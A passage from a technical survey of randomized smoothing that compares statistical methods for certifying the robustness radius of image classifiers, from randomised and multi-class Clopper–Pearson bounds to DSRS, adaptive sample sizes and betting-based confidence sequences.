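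Section 2's impossibility result for bounds with exact coverage does not apply here, because it concerns bounds computed from the votes alone.

The randomised bound is also optimal in that, for any value q below the true p, no other lower bound with the same guarantee and the same n votes is more likely to exceed q. Setting q to one half shows that when $p_A$ is above one half, no other such bound certifies the input more often. The proof treats the bound as a test of q against p and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies the radius theorem. Voráček notes that without the extra random number, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds are already the shortest possible.

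For a unanimous vote, the randomised bound is $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$ if W is larger than α. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the radius exceeds 3.84σ in half of such cases and 3.91σ in a tenth of them, whereas the ordinary bound always gives 3.81σ. The curve therefore falls over a short range of radii instead of dropping abruptly. If W is at most α, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, which happens in one of every thousand unanimous votes on average. This is allowed, although it looks absurd, because these failures fall within the part of the permitted error rate that the ordinary bound leaves unused.

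The gain at the usual sample size is thus small, and the randomization has practical drawbacks. Two people with identical votes can report different radii, and redrawing W until the radius looks good voids the guarantee. The ordinary bound has no W to redraw, which may be reason enough to keep it when n is large.

### The 2019 recipe in 2026

Researchers still use the recipe largely as published, including outside image classification. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) uses the same tail inversion for models whose output is itself random. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to perceptual hashing, which platforms use to recognise re-uploads of known images. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays similar when an image changes slightly. Two images match if their codes are close enough, so an evader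 alters a banned image until it no longer matches.

Their defence adds noise to both the stored image and the upload, compares the hashes, and takes a vote between "match" and "no match". It uses 100 samples to choose the answer and 5,000 new ones to count the votes for it, then computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound in its beta form with α = 0.001. These settings match those of 2019 except for the smaller n. The defence also alters each image slightly before publication so that later copies match it more reliably.

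Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes on 300 matching pairs each. With the full defence, seven of the eight had the same mean certified radius, 0.2993. This equals the ceiling for σ = 0.10 and n = 5,000, which is 0.10 × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/5000)). All or nearly all of the pairs must therefore have received unanimous votes, so the mean radius can't be used to tell which of the seven hashes is the most robust.

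One of them, C-PDNA, came with its own deterministic verifier, which had certified a mean radius of 0.2968. The paper compares this radius directly with the one from smoothing, but the smoothed radius depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples it could not have exceeded 0.246, and with 100,000 it could have reached 0.381.

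## Correcting several estimates at once

CERTIFY bounds only the candidate class's probability and assigns all the remaining probability to a single other class. When many classes share that remainder, CERTIFY can abstain even if one class is clearly the most likely.

### A clear leader without a majority

Suppose that f returns class A with probability 0.45 and class B with probability 0.10, and that 45 other ImageNet classes get 0.01 each. A is more than four times as likely as any rival. The shortcut $p_B = 1 - p_A$ nevertheless gives the runner-up 0.55, which would beat A even at the clean input. The two-class formula then gives a negative radius, and more samples don't help, because sampling error isn't the cause. The full formula gives

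$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.45)-\Phi^{-1}(0.10)\right) = \frac{\sigma}{2}(-0.126+1.282) = 0.58\sigma.$$

The theorem from Cohen and colleagues requires only that the lower bound on $p_A$ be at least as large as the upper bound on $p_B$. Neither bound has to exceed one half. Certifying this input therefore requires bounding both probabilities.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the shortcut in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* because, they say, the full formula needs more than C times as many samples when there are C classes. That seems wrong, since each noise sample votes for one class and a single tally already contains the count for every class. The drawback of the full formula is that α has to cover more than one bound.

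### Two bounds from one tally

The cautious approach bounds every class's probability and divides α by the number of classes. Delattre and colleagues take this as the correct baseline.

Voráček divides α between only two bounds, a lower bound for A and an upper bound for the most frequent other class. Delattre and colleagues call this allocation flawed and cite a multinomial counterexample to using α/2. They are right if all the intervals must hold at once, but the radius doesn't require this, provided that a separate first batch of votes has fixed the candidate A, as in CERTIFY.

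Let B be the class with the highest true probability, $p_B$, among A's rivals. B is unknown but fixed, so an upper bound computed from its count fails with probability at most α/2. The procedure uses the largest count among the rivals, which is at least B's count, and a larger count gives a larger upper bound. The reported bound can therefore fall below $p_B$ only if the bound computed from B's count does too. The lower bound on A's probability also fails with probability at most α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α, however many classes there are.

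The argument also holds when the candidate A is not the most likely class. In that case, A's lower bound can exceed the rivals' upper bound only if one of the two bounds has failed.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček found an average certified radius of 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 with separate bounds. How he divided α made no significant difference.

Separate bounds on A and the runner-up can give a slightly smaller radius than a bound on A alone when A has almost all the votes. After 100,000 unanimous votes, halving α lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.79σ, and the bound on the runner-up does not offset any of this loss.

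Cullen and colleagues also present the certificate with separate bounds on the probabilities of the top two classes, citing Goodman's 1965 method for bounding several proportions at once. Goodman's intervals use a large-sample approximation, so they lack the finite-sample guarantee of Clopper–Pearson bounds.

### T-CERTIFY and the search over splits

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, proposed an algorithm called T-CERTIFY, which lets the split of α vary. It gives a share α′ to the lower bound on $p_A$ and the remaining α − α′ to the upper bound on $p_B$. If $N_j$ is the number of votes for rival j, the upper bound is the smallest p for which

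$$\sum_{j}\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\le N_j]\le \alpha-\alpha'.$$

The sum is a union bound over the rival classes. A class with far fewer votes than the runner-up adds almost nothing to it, so only close competitors loosen the bound noticeably. By the argument above, the largest term alone would be enough.

T-CERTIFY tries ten splits, with α′ equal to 0.1α, 0.2α and so on up to α, and reports the largest radius. The last split gives CERTIFY's radius, so T-CERTIFY never reports a smaller radius than CERTIFY on the same votes.

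The theorem bounds the failure probability of the reported radius by α, but its proof assumes a split fixed in advance, and T-CERTIFY picks the split after seeing the votes. The added failure probability is limited because the bounds are nested. If any of the ten lower bounds is too high, then so is the one computed with the full α, which happens with probability at most α. If any of the upper bounds is too low, then so is the one computed with 0.9α, which happens with probability at most 0.9α. The probability that at least one split fails is therefore at most 1.9α, or 0.0019 at the usual setting.

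Dividing α by 1.9 restores the stated guarantee and lowers the largest radius at n = 100,000 from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Choosing the split from the first batch of votes requires no further reduction in α.

Most of the gain comes from bounding $p_B$ separately. With $p_A$ = 0.6, $p_B$ = 0.1 and 100,000 samples whose frequencies match these probabilities, CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.24σ, and bounding both probabilities with an equal split of α gives 0.75σ. Searching for a better split adds less than 0.001σ. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, T-CERTIFY certified more images than CERTIFY at each radius, with larger gains at larger σ.

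T-CERTIFY still can't certify the first example because it gives a radius of zero to any split whose lower bound on $p_A$ is at or below one half. Feng and colleagues require a bound above one half to make sure that A is the top class, but a lower bound on $p_A$ above the upper bound on its rivals' probabilities would prove the same thing.

### Grouping the classes

Delattre and colleagues designed their class partitioning method to make a union bound over classes less wasteful. The method uses a first batch of 100 votes to sort the classes into buckets. The leader and the runner-up get a bucket each, and all remaining classes share a third. If the shared bucket has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves its most frequent class into a new bucket, and repeats this until it no longer does. The method then uses a fresh batch to compute a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound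 for every other bucket, each with an equal share of α. It uses the largest upper bound in place of $p_B$.

On ImageNet the method usually ended with three to five buckets, so each bound got a third to a fifth of α instead of a thousandth. Delattre and colleagues report the gains as curves, computed with 10,000 samples per image. The new curve stays close to CERTIFY's at low noise and to the full union bound's at high noise, and in between it can beat both. The improvement was slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to correct for.

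The benefit of grouping depends on how the votes are spread. Suppose the top two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30, and 25 small classes share the rest. Three buckets are then usually enough, and 10,000 samples give a radius of about 0.16σ, compared with 0.14σ for the union bound over 1,000 classes.

In the example with 0.45 and 0.10, the grouping backfires. The 45 small classes get about one vote each in the first batch, so the method can't tell which of them to separate. It typically ends with about 21 buckets, and the shared one still holds a true probability of about 0.26. This number then replaces the runner-up's 0.10. The table shows the radii for α = 0.001 when the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities:

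| Method | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY or T-CERTIFY | abstains | abstains |
| Class partitioning (typical) | 0.09σ | 0.20σ |
| Union bound over 1,000 classes | 0.36σ | 0.51σ |
| Two bounds with α/2 each | 0.42σ | 0.53σ |
| True probabilities | 0.58σ | 0.58σ |

With the same candidate and votes, class partitioning never gives a better result than two bounds with α/2 each. It has at least three buckets, so each bound gets at most α/3, and its fullest rival bucket has at least as many votes as the most frequent rival class. Using two bounds seems better whenever the candidate was chosen using a separate batch.

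### Scores instead of votes

Clopper–Pearson bounds apply only to yes-or-no outcomes. If the smoothed quantity is the average of a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a network assigns to class A, the sum of the sampled scores is no longer binomial. Three other bounds are common, and all of them require independent samples and hold at every sample size n.

Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores lie in a known range. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the observed average exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound

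$$\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average of the n scores. The margin is the same whether the scores are nearly constant or jump between 0 and 1.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance V:

$$\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The middle term is small when the scores vary little. The last term accounts for the error in estimating the variance from the same samples. The 2 inside the logarithm comes from another union bound, because the estimates of the mean and the variance can each fail. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) states the bound with ln(1/α) instead, but the usual proof then shows only that the failure probability is at most 2α.

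The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the whole distribution of scores. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed share of scores at or above s is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the true probability, for every threshold s at once. Nobody has to choose the thresholds in advance or divide α among them. Subtracting ε from every share also lowers the implied average by at most ε.

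Take an average score of 0.9, with n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. The table shows how far each lower bound falls below 0.9, first for scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 and then for plain votes, whose standard deviation is 0.3:

| Bound | Scores that vary little | Votes of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | up to 0.062 | 0.062 |
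| Clopper–Pearson | does not apply | 0.033 |

For the steady scores, the Hoeffding bound guarantees that the average stays above one half up to a distance of 1.00σ. The empirical Bernstein bound gives 1.16σ, and the exact average would give 1.28σ. For votes, Clopper–Pearson is clearly the best of the four. Empirical Bernstein is also loose when there are few samples. At n = 100 its last term is 0.18, almost as large as the whole Hoeffding margin of 0.19.

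Scores can also reduce the two-class problem to a single estimate. One subtracts the highest rival score from A's score for each noise sample, then averages the differences. As *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* explains, this average is never larger than the gap between the average scores of the top two classes, so a positive lower bound on it proves that A leads. This method needs no union bound over classes, but the differences range from −1 to 1, which doubles the Hoeffding margin.

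### Certifying confidence

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* uses the whole distribution of scores to certify that the average stays above a chosen level. Different distributions can have the same average. The average is 0.55 if every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55, and also if 55% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0. A certificate based only on the average has to allow for the second case, so it guarantees a majority score only within a radius of 0.13σ.

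The better certificate cuts the range of scores into layers at thresholds $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_m$. Let $L_j$ be a lower bound on the probability that the score reaches $s_j$. Reaching a threshold is a yes-or-no event, so the Gaussian certificate function applies to each layer separately. At distance r, the average score is at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(L_j)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),\qquad s_0=0.$$

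In the worst case, the score falls in steps along the direction of the perturbation, and all layers reach their minimum together. The sum decreases as the distance r grows, so a binary search can find the largest r at which the sum stays above the chosen level. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this certificate outperformed the one based on the average by a significant margin.

The bounds $L_j$ come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and sampling error removes much of the advantage. If the true distribution were known, the constant score of 0.55 would have an infinite radius. With 1,000 samples, the inequality guarantees only that the score reaches 0.55 with probability at least 0.938, and the certified distance for a majority score is 0.21σ. With 100,000 samples, that distance is 1.17σ.

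The inequality subtracts the same ε at every threshold, although a share near 1 is much easier to estimate than one near 0.5. An ordinary union bound does better. With 20 thresholds fixed in advance (0.05, 0.10 and so on) and a Clopper–Pearson bound computed for each with α/20, the constant score gets a radius of 1.00σ from 1,000 samples and 2.39σ from 100,000.

### Knowing more about the classifier

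Any additional fact about the real classifier can rule out some of the bad classifiers that the standard certificate has to allow for, but that fact must also be established.

One such fact is the gradient of the smoothed probability at x, which gives the direction and steepness of its fastest change. The worst-case classifier has the steepest possible slope, so evidence of a gentler slope can justify a larger radius. The gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f_A(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$, where $f_A$ is 1 if f returns A and 0 otherwise, so it can be estimated from the same noisy runs.

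The gradient is hard to estimate because it has so many dimensions. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with $p_A$ = 0.9, the true gradient has a length of at most 0.18/σ. Simply averaging 100,000 noise samples gives a vector whose random error has a length of about 1.2/σ. More careful estimators can reduce this error, but Li and colleagues report that gradient-based certificates improve the radius only marginally in practice and require many samples.

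Delattre and colleagues instead use the largest slope of the base classifier's scores near x. They search for it by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point and so doesn't give an upper limit. For a 110-layer network trained with σ = 0.25, the search found a slope of 25, while the limit that could be proved from the network's layers was about 3 trillion. They therefore describe the resulting radii as approximations, not guarantees. A confidence bound on the votes can't correct the error from missing a steeper point, because that error doesn't come from the noise samples.

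### A second noise distribution

Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS) measures the probabilities $P_A$ and $Q_A$ that f returns the top class under two noise distributions, P and Q. P defines the smoothed classifier, while Q only provides additional information about f. On ImageNet, Q is P restricted to draws below a certain length.

Suppose $P_A$ is 0.6. With ordinary Gaussian noise in many dimensions, the worst-case classifier, which has a flat boundary, would also return A on about 60% of the shorter draws. If the real network returns A on 99% of them, it can't be that classifier. The network's errors must lie farther out, so it may take a larger perturbation to make them common enough to change the smoothed prediction.

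For a given perturbation, let C($P_A$, $Q_A$) be the lowest probability of A after the shift among all classifiers with these two values. A radius r is certified if C stays above one half for every perturbation shorter than r. The noise is the same in all directions, so testing one direction is enough, and a binary search finds the largest r that passes.

Sampling gives an interval for each of the two probabilities, and the two intervals form a rectangle of possible pairs. Li and colleagues take 50,000 samples from each distribution and allow each interval a failure probability of α/2. By the union bound, the true pair lies in the rectangle with probability at least 1 − α. The certificate must then hold for every pair in the rectangle.

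Checking only the corner with the two lowest values would be unsafe, because a higher $Q_A$ can weaken the certificate. For a fixed $P_A$, the function C is smallest when $Q_A$ equals the value that the ordinary worst classifier would have, and it rises as $Q_A$ moves away in either direction.

Li and colleagues prove that C is convex and that its lowest value for a given $P_A$ never falls as $P_A$ increases. The same is true with the two probabilities exchanged. The worst pair must therefore lie on the edge where $P_A$ is lowest or on the edge where $Q_A$ is lowest, and they find it as follows:

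1. Take the lowest $P_A$ in the rectangle, find the ordinary worst classifier for it, and compute q, the probability that this classifier returns A under Q.
2. If q lies inside the interval for $Q_A$, the worst pair is the lowest $P_A$ with q. The second noise has ruled out nothing, and the radius is the ordinary one for that $P_A$.
3. If q lies above the interval, the worst pair is the lowest $P_A$ with the highest $Q_A$.
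4. If q lies below the interval, the worst pair has the lowest $Q_A$. Find the worst classifier for that $Q_A$ alone, compute its probability of A under P, and take the nearest value in the interval for $P_A$.

DSRS then computes C for this one pair, and if the result is above one half, every other pair in the rectangle passes too. The computation uses numerical integration, and Li and colleagues subtract the largest possible integration error before comparing the result with one half. On ImageNet, these steps took about 3 seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds for the sampling.

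In the 2022 tests, the ordinary certificate used all 100,000 samples to estimate $P_A$, so both methods used the same number of samples. For models trained with simple noise augmentation, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. These gains are for a modified Gaussian noise that puts more weight on short draws. Ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the ordinary certificate did about as well or slightly better.

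In theory the gain could be much larger. If f makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest draws, DSRS with suitable noise can certify a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a 224-by-224 colour image that is 7.8σ. But this result needs $Q_A$ to be exactly 1, and even a unanimous vote can't prove that. In simulations that allowed for sampling error, the radius largely stopped growing with d, although it remained larger than the ordinary one.

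## Choosing the number of noise samples

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, with 100,000 noise samples for each. Every sample requires one run of the network, so the time is proportional to n. At 15 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours on one graphics card, and the certification has to be repeated if the model is retrained. Park and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that sampling makes smoothing difficult to deploy where answers are needed quickly.

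Using 100,000 noise samples is only a convention. This is far more than necessary for many inputs, but choosing a smaller number by looking at the votes can invalidate the guarantee.

### What a smaller sample costs

A certificate from 1,000 samples is as valid as one from 100,000, because the Clopper–Pearson bound allows for the sample size. The smaller sample usually gives a shorter radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, worked out how much shorter. They approximate the lower bound by $p_A - z_\alpha\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)/n}$, where $z_\alpha$ is 3.09 for α = 0.001, and put it into the radius formula. Averaged over a test set, the radius from n samples is then roughly this fraction of the radius from unlimited samples:

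$$1-\Theta\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n}.$$

Θ is 1.64 if every input has a $p_A$ of at least 0.8, and 2 if the values of $p_A$ are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The noise level σ cancels out. The formula gives a forecast for planning. An error in it can't make a certificate false, because the certificates still come from the exact binomial bound.

Seferis and colleagues also measured the average radius, using the 2019 models. These are the results for σ = 1, with the formula's prediction for Θ = 1.64:

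| Noise samples | CIFAR-10 radius | ImageNet radius | CIFAR-10, share of the radius at 10,000 | ImageNet, same share | Formula, same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.284 | 0.425 | 55% | 49% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.448 | 0.663 | 87% | 76% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.513 | 0.875 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting n from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius by 13% on CIFAR-10, close to the forecast, but by 24% on ImageNet, probably because many ImageNet votes are nearly unanimous. The formula treats the proportional loss as roughly constant for $p_A$ above 0.8, which is a fair approximation only up to about 0.99. Beyond that, the maximum certifiable radius matters more, and it falls by 23%, from 3.20σ to 2.46σ.

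The paper derives that certified accuracy at a fixed radius r falls by at most $z_\alpha/\sqrt n$, or about 10 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 3 at n = 10,000. Certifying r requires a lower bound on $p_A$ of at least Φ(r/σ), so the procedure fails to certify inputs whose $p_A$ exceeds this threshold by less than the margin of error. That margin is at most $z_\alpha/(2\sqrt n)$, and if the values of $p_A$ are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a band of that width contains a share $z_\alpha/\sqrt n$ of the inputs.

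The measured loss, averaged over radii, stayed below this limit, but the loss at a single radius can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5. With 1,000 samples they would have certified none, because the largest radius they could certify would have been 1.23.

Extra samples can only bring the certified radius closer to the true one, so raising $p_A$ is sometimes a better use of computation. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2021) compares the two in a statistical model fitted to one image. Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 50,000 raised the expected radius by 28%. Averaging the outputs of 50 separately trained networks, which takes the same number of network runs, raised it by 191%.

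### Testing one radius instead of finding the largest

Papers usually report certified accuracy at a few fixed radii. For each image, this only requires deciding whether $p_A$ exceeds the threshold $p_0 = \Phi(r/\sigma)$, not finding the largest certifiable radius. For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.69, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to show that $p_A$ exceeds it at α = 0.001, because $0.69^{19}$ is below 0.001.

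When the votes are not unanimous, the number of samples depends mainly on the distance between $p_A$ and the threshold. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in the 1940s, is optimal for someone who knows both numbers and only has to find out which of them is generating the votes. On average it needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p_A\ln\frac{p_A}{p_0}+(1-p_A)\ln\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_0}}$$

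samples to reject $p_0$. With the threshold at 0.69, this is about 55 samples if $p_A$ is 0.9 and about 40,000 if $p_A$ is 0.7. A real test doesn't know $p_A$ and needs somewhat more.

Fixing n at 100,000 therefore wastes most of the samples on easy inputs. Voráček notes that with that many samples, the chance of wrongly refusing a certificate is extremely small unless $p_A$ is close to the threshold. For example, if $p_A$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the probability that even 1,000 samples put $p_A$ on the wrong side is about two in a billion.

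### Why stopping at the first success breaks the guarantee

Since $p_A$ is unknown, an efficient test has to use the votes seen so far to decide when to stop sampling. But the Clopper–Pearson guarantee covers only a single bound at a sample size fixed in advance. It does not cover adding 100 samples at a time and recomputing the bound until it clears the threshold, because each new bound is another chance for a false success.

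Suppose two classes each have probability 0.5, so any certificate is false. A single test on 100 votes certifies the candidate with probability 0.0009. If someone discards each failed batch and tries again with a fresh one, the probability of getting a false certificate within 1,000 attempts is 0.59.

Adding each new batch to the old votes raises the failure probability less, because successive counts overlap. But someone who checks after every vote from the 100th to the 100,000th still has a failure probability of about 3% under a normal approximation, thirty times the nominal 0.1%. With no limit on n, a false certificate is certain, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed frequency will eventually differ from 0.5 by more than any fixed number of standard deviations.

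For the same reason, one can't add noise samples and test again after a result falls just short. Voráček notes that a standard test on 100,000 samples uses up all of α, leaving none for a second test. But giving up early never produces a false certificate.

### Staged testing with a divided α

Horváth and colleagues allow a few looks and pay for each of them. Their algorithm, CERTIFYADP, tests one radius r chosen in advance:

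1. Choose the candidate class from a separate small batch, as in CERTIFY.
2. Draw a fresh batch of 100 samples and compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability with failure probability α/s, where s is the number of stages. If the bound is high enough for r, certify r.
3. Compute an upper bound too. If even this is too low for r, abstain.
4. Otherwise repeat the test with fresh batches of 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000 samples, and abstain if the last one doesn't settle the matter.

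With four stages, each lower bound may fail with probability 0.00025, so by the union bound the total probability of a false certificate is at most 0.001. The upper bounds have a separate error probability β, which limits only the chance of abandoning an input that could have been certified. The last batch uses about 120,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which keeps the largest certifiable radius the same despite the smaller α.

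On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary noise-trained network and r = σ = 0.25, the first stage settled 75.4% of images, the second 16.0%, the third 5.6% and the fourth 3.0%. The average was about 4,900 samples per image, a twentieth of the usual number. The 3% of images that reached the fourth stage used about 80% of all the samples.

The saving depends on the radius. It was sixfold at r = 0.75, or 3σ, where the threshold is 0.9987. Even if all 100 samples agree, they can't establish that threshold, so the first stage can abstain but can't certify. The largest reported saving, 55-fold, was for an ensemble of ten networks at r = 0.25.

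Voráček calls this method "only a heuristics". The stage sizes are heuristic, but the error guarantee is sound. The method wastes some votes. The union bound doesn't require independent stages, so each stage could have reused the earlier votes, provided the sample sizes were fixed in advance.

### A sample size for each input

In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) still try to find a large radius for every input. The user chooses a maximum sample size, such as 100,000, and how much radius they will give up by using fewer samples, such as 0.05. The method draws 1,000 pilot samples and computes a rough interval for $p_A$. It then uses a precomputed table to find the sample size needed at each end of the interval, takes the larger, and draws the remaining samples.

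Inputs with a high $p_A$ get the most samples, because their radius is the most sensitive to errors in the probability. For σ = 1 and an acceptable loss of 0.05, an input with $p_A$ = 0.9 needs about 6,000 samples, while one whose pilot votes all agree needs about 82,000.

On ImageNet with σ = 1, this method used 26,000 samples on average and certified 500 images in 250 minutes instead of 962. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got 26,000 samples. Most of the benefit was at large radii. At radius 3.5, the method certified 13.4% of images correctly, while the uniform sample size certified none because 26,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.46. At radius 1.0, the method certified slightly fewer images correctly, 31.8% compared with 32.6%.

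The loss on an individual image can exceed the acceptable loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the chosen sample size keeps the loss within the acceptable level with high probability, but they define the loss as if the observed frequency equalled $p_A$ exactly for both the smaller and the larger sample. In practice, the observed frequency varies between runs. With σ = 1, $p_A$ = 0.9 and 6,000 samples, this variation gives the certified radius a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the actual loss will often exceed 0.05.

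Reusing the pilot votes might make a certificate false, though missing the target does not. The published algorithm uses these votes both to choose the sample size n and to compute the final bound, so the final count is not binomial with n fixed in advance, and the Clopper–Pearson proof does not cover it. The extra error is probably small. Setting the pilot votes aside removes it, because the remaining votes are independent of the choice of n, but this requires 1,000 more samples per image.

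### Confidence sequences and the doubling schedule

Voráček replaces the single confidence interval with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval $I_t$ after every vote t such that

$$\Pr\left[\,p_A\in I_t \text{ for all } t\ge 1\,\right]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

All the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α, so one can check the result after every vote and either stop, for any reason, or keep sampling if the test is undecided.

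One way to build such a sequence is to divide α among infinitely many Clopper–Pearson intervals. Computing one after every vote is wasteful, since the shares of α then have to shrink very fast. Voráček computes a new interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. At $t = 2^k$, the interval may fail with probability

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)},$$

which is α/2 after 2 votes, α/6 after 4, α/12 after 8, and so on. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the terms cancel in the sum and the total is exactly α. Between two checks, the last interval remains valid, and it rests on more than half of the votes drawn so far.

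After 131,072 votes, k is 17 and the share is α/306. The margin of error is then about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 for a single test at α = 0.001. If one computed an interval after every vote t and gave it α/(t(t+1)), the margin would be 7.4. In general, the width of the interval under the doubling schedule is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln\ln t}{t}},$$

and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate.

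### Betting against a probability

Voráček's other construction tests whether A's probability could be p by betting on the votes at odds that would be fair if it were. A winning bet that the next vote is for A returns 1/p times the stake, and a winning bet that it is not returns 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If the probability is p, no strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence against p.

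The player starts with a wealth of 1 and divides all of it between the two outcomes before each vote. The share staked on A is an estimate of A's probability from the earlier votes. Before vote τ, with H earlier votes for A, it is

$$\hat q_\tau=\frac{H+\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

The added half keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1. Without it, the player would stake everything on A after a first vote for A, and lose everything at the first vote for another class. Let $s_\tau$ be the share staked on the outcome that vote τ actually had, which is $\hat q_\tau$ if the vote went to A and $1-\hat q_\tau$ if it didn't. If m of the first t votes went to A, the wealth after t votes is

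$$W_t(p)=\frac{s_1\,s_2\cdots s_t}{p^{\,m}\,(1-p)^{\,t-m}}.$$

If p is the true probability, the expected multiplier for each vote is $p\cdot\hat q_\tau/p+(1-p)(1-\hat q_\tau)/(1-p)=1$, whatever happened before. The wealth is then what mathematicians call a martingale, and because it is never negative, Ville's inequality applies:

$$\Pr\left[\,\sup_{t\ge 1} W_t(p)\ge \frac1\alpha\,\right]\le\alpha.$$

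The inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α, however long the game runs. With α = 0.001, one can therefore reject p as soon as the wealth reaches 1,000, without a union bound.

The confidence sequence consists of all values of p not yet rejected. The stakes don't depend on p, and the logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p with its minimum at the observed frequency, so there is no need to play a separate game for every p. To certify a fixed radius, one game against the threshold $p_0$ is enough. If the wealth reaches 1,000 while the observed frequency is above $p_0$, the wealth against every smaller p is at least as large, so those values are rejected too.

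### A short run by hand

Suppose we want to know whether class A has a majority, so the threshold is 0.5. The stake on A is doubled if A gets the vote, and the stake on "not A" is doubled if it doesn't. The first six votes are A, A, B, A, A, A:

| Vote | Share staked on A | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.750 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
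| A | 0.700 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| A | 0.750 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

The vote for B reduces the wealth by two thirds, and three more votes for A bring it back above 1. If all further votes also go to A, the multiplier approaches 2. The wealth is 989 after 18 votes, just short of the target, and 1,822 after 19, so the test stops there and certifies that A has a majority.

With the same votes, the doubling schedule takes longer. At its check after 16 votes, A has 15. A fair coin does at least that well with probability 0.00026, which is more than the permitted α/20, or 0.00005. The next check, after 32 votes, succeeds. Fixing n = 14 in advance would have certified A with 13 of 14 votes, but the doubling schedule needs more votes because it allows stopping at any time.

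### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, measuring the average number of samples needed to decide whether a fixed radius holds. For the union-bound schedule, he increased the sample size by a factor of 1.1 between checks instead of doubling it, and adjusted the shares of α to match.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged testing | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
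| Union-bound schedule | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All three methods limit the probability of a false certificate to α, so using fewer samples does not weaken the guarantee. Betting's advantage over the union-bound schedule is less certain. At r = 0.5, both averages have a reported spread of ±157, which is larger than the difference between them. With a retrained network, betting needed 2,206 samples at r = 0.5 and the union-bound schedule needed 2,665, but at r = 2 betting needed 3,932 and the schedule 3,717. Staged testing needed the most samples in every case.

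The number of samples needed depends heavily on the network. After retraining, the betting method took four times as many samples at r = 0.5. An input whose $p_A$ is very close to the threshold can keep a confidence sequence running almost indefinitely. In practice, someone has to set a sample limit and abstain when the test reaches it, which preserves the guarantee.

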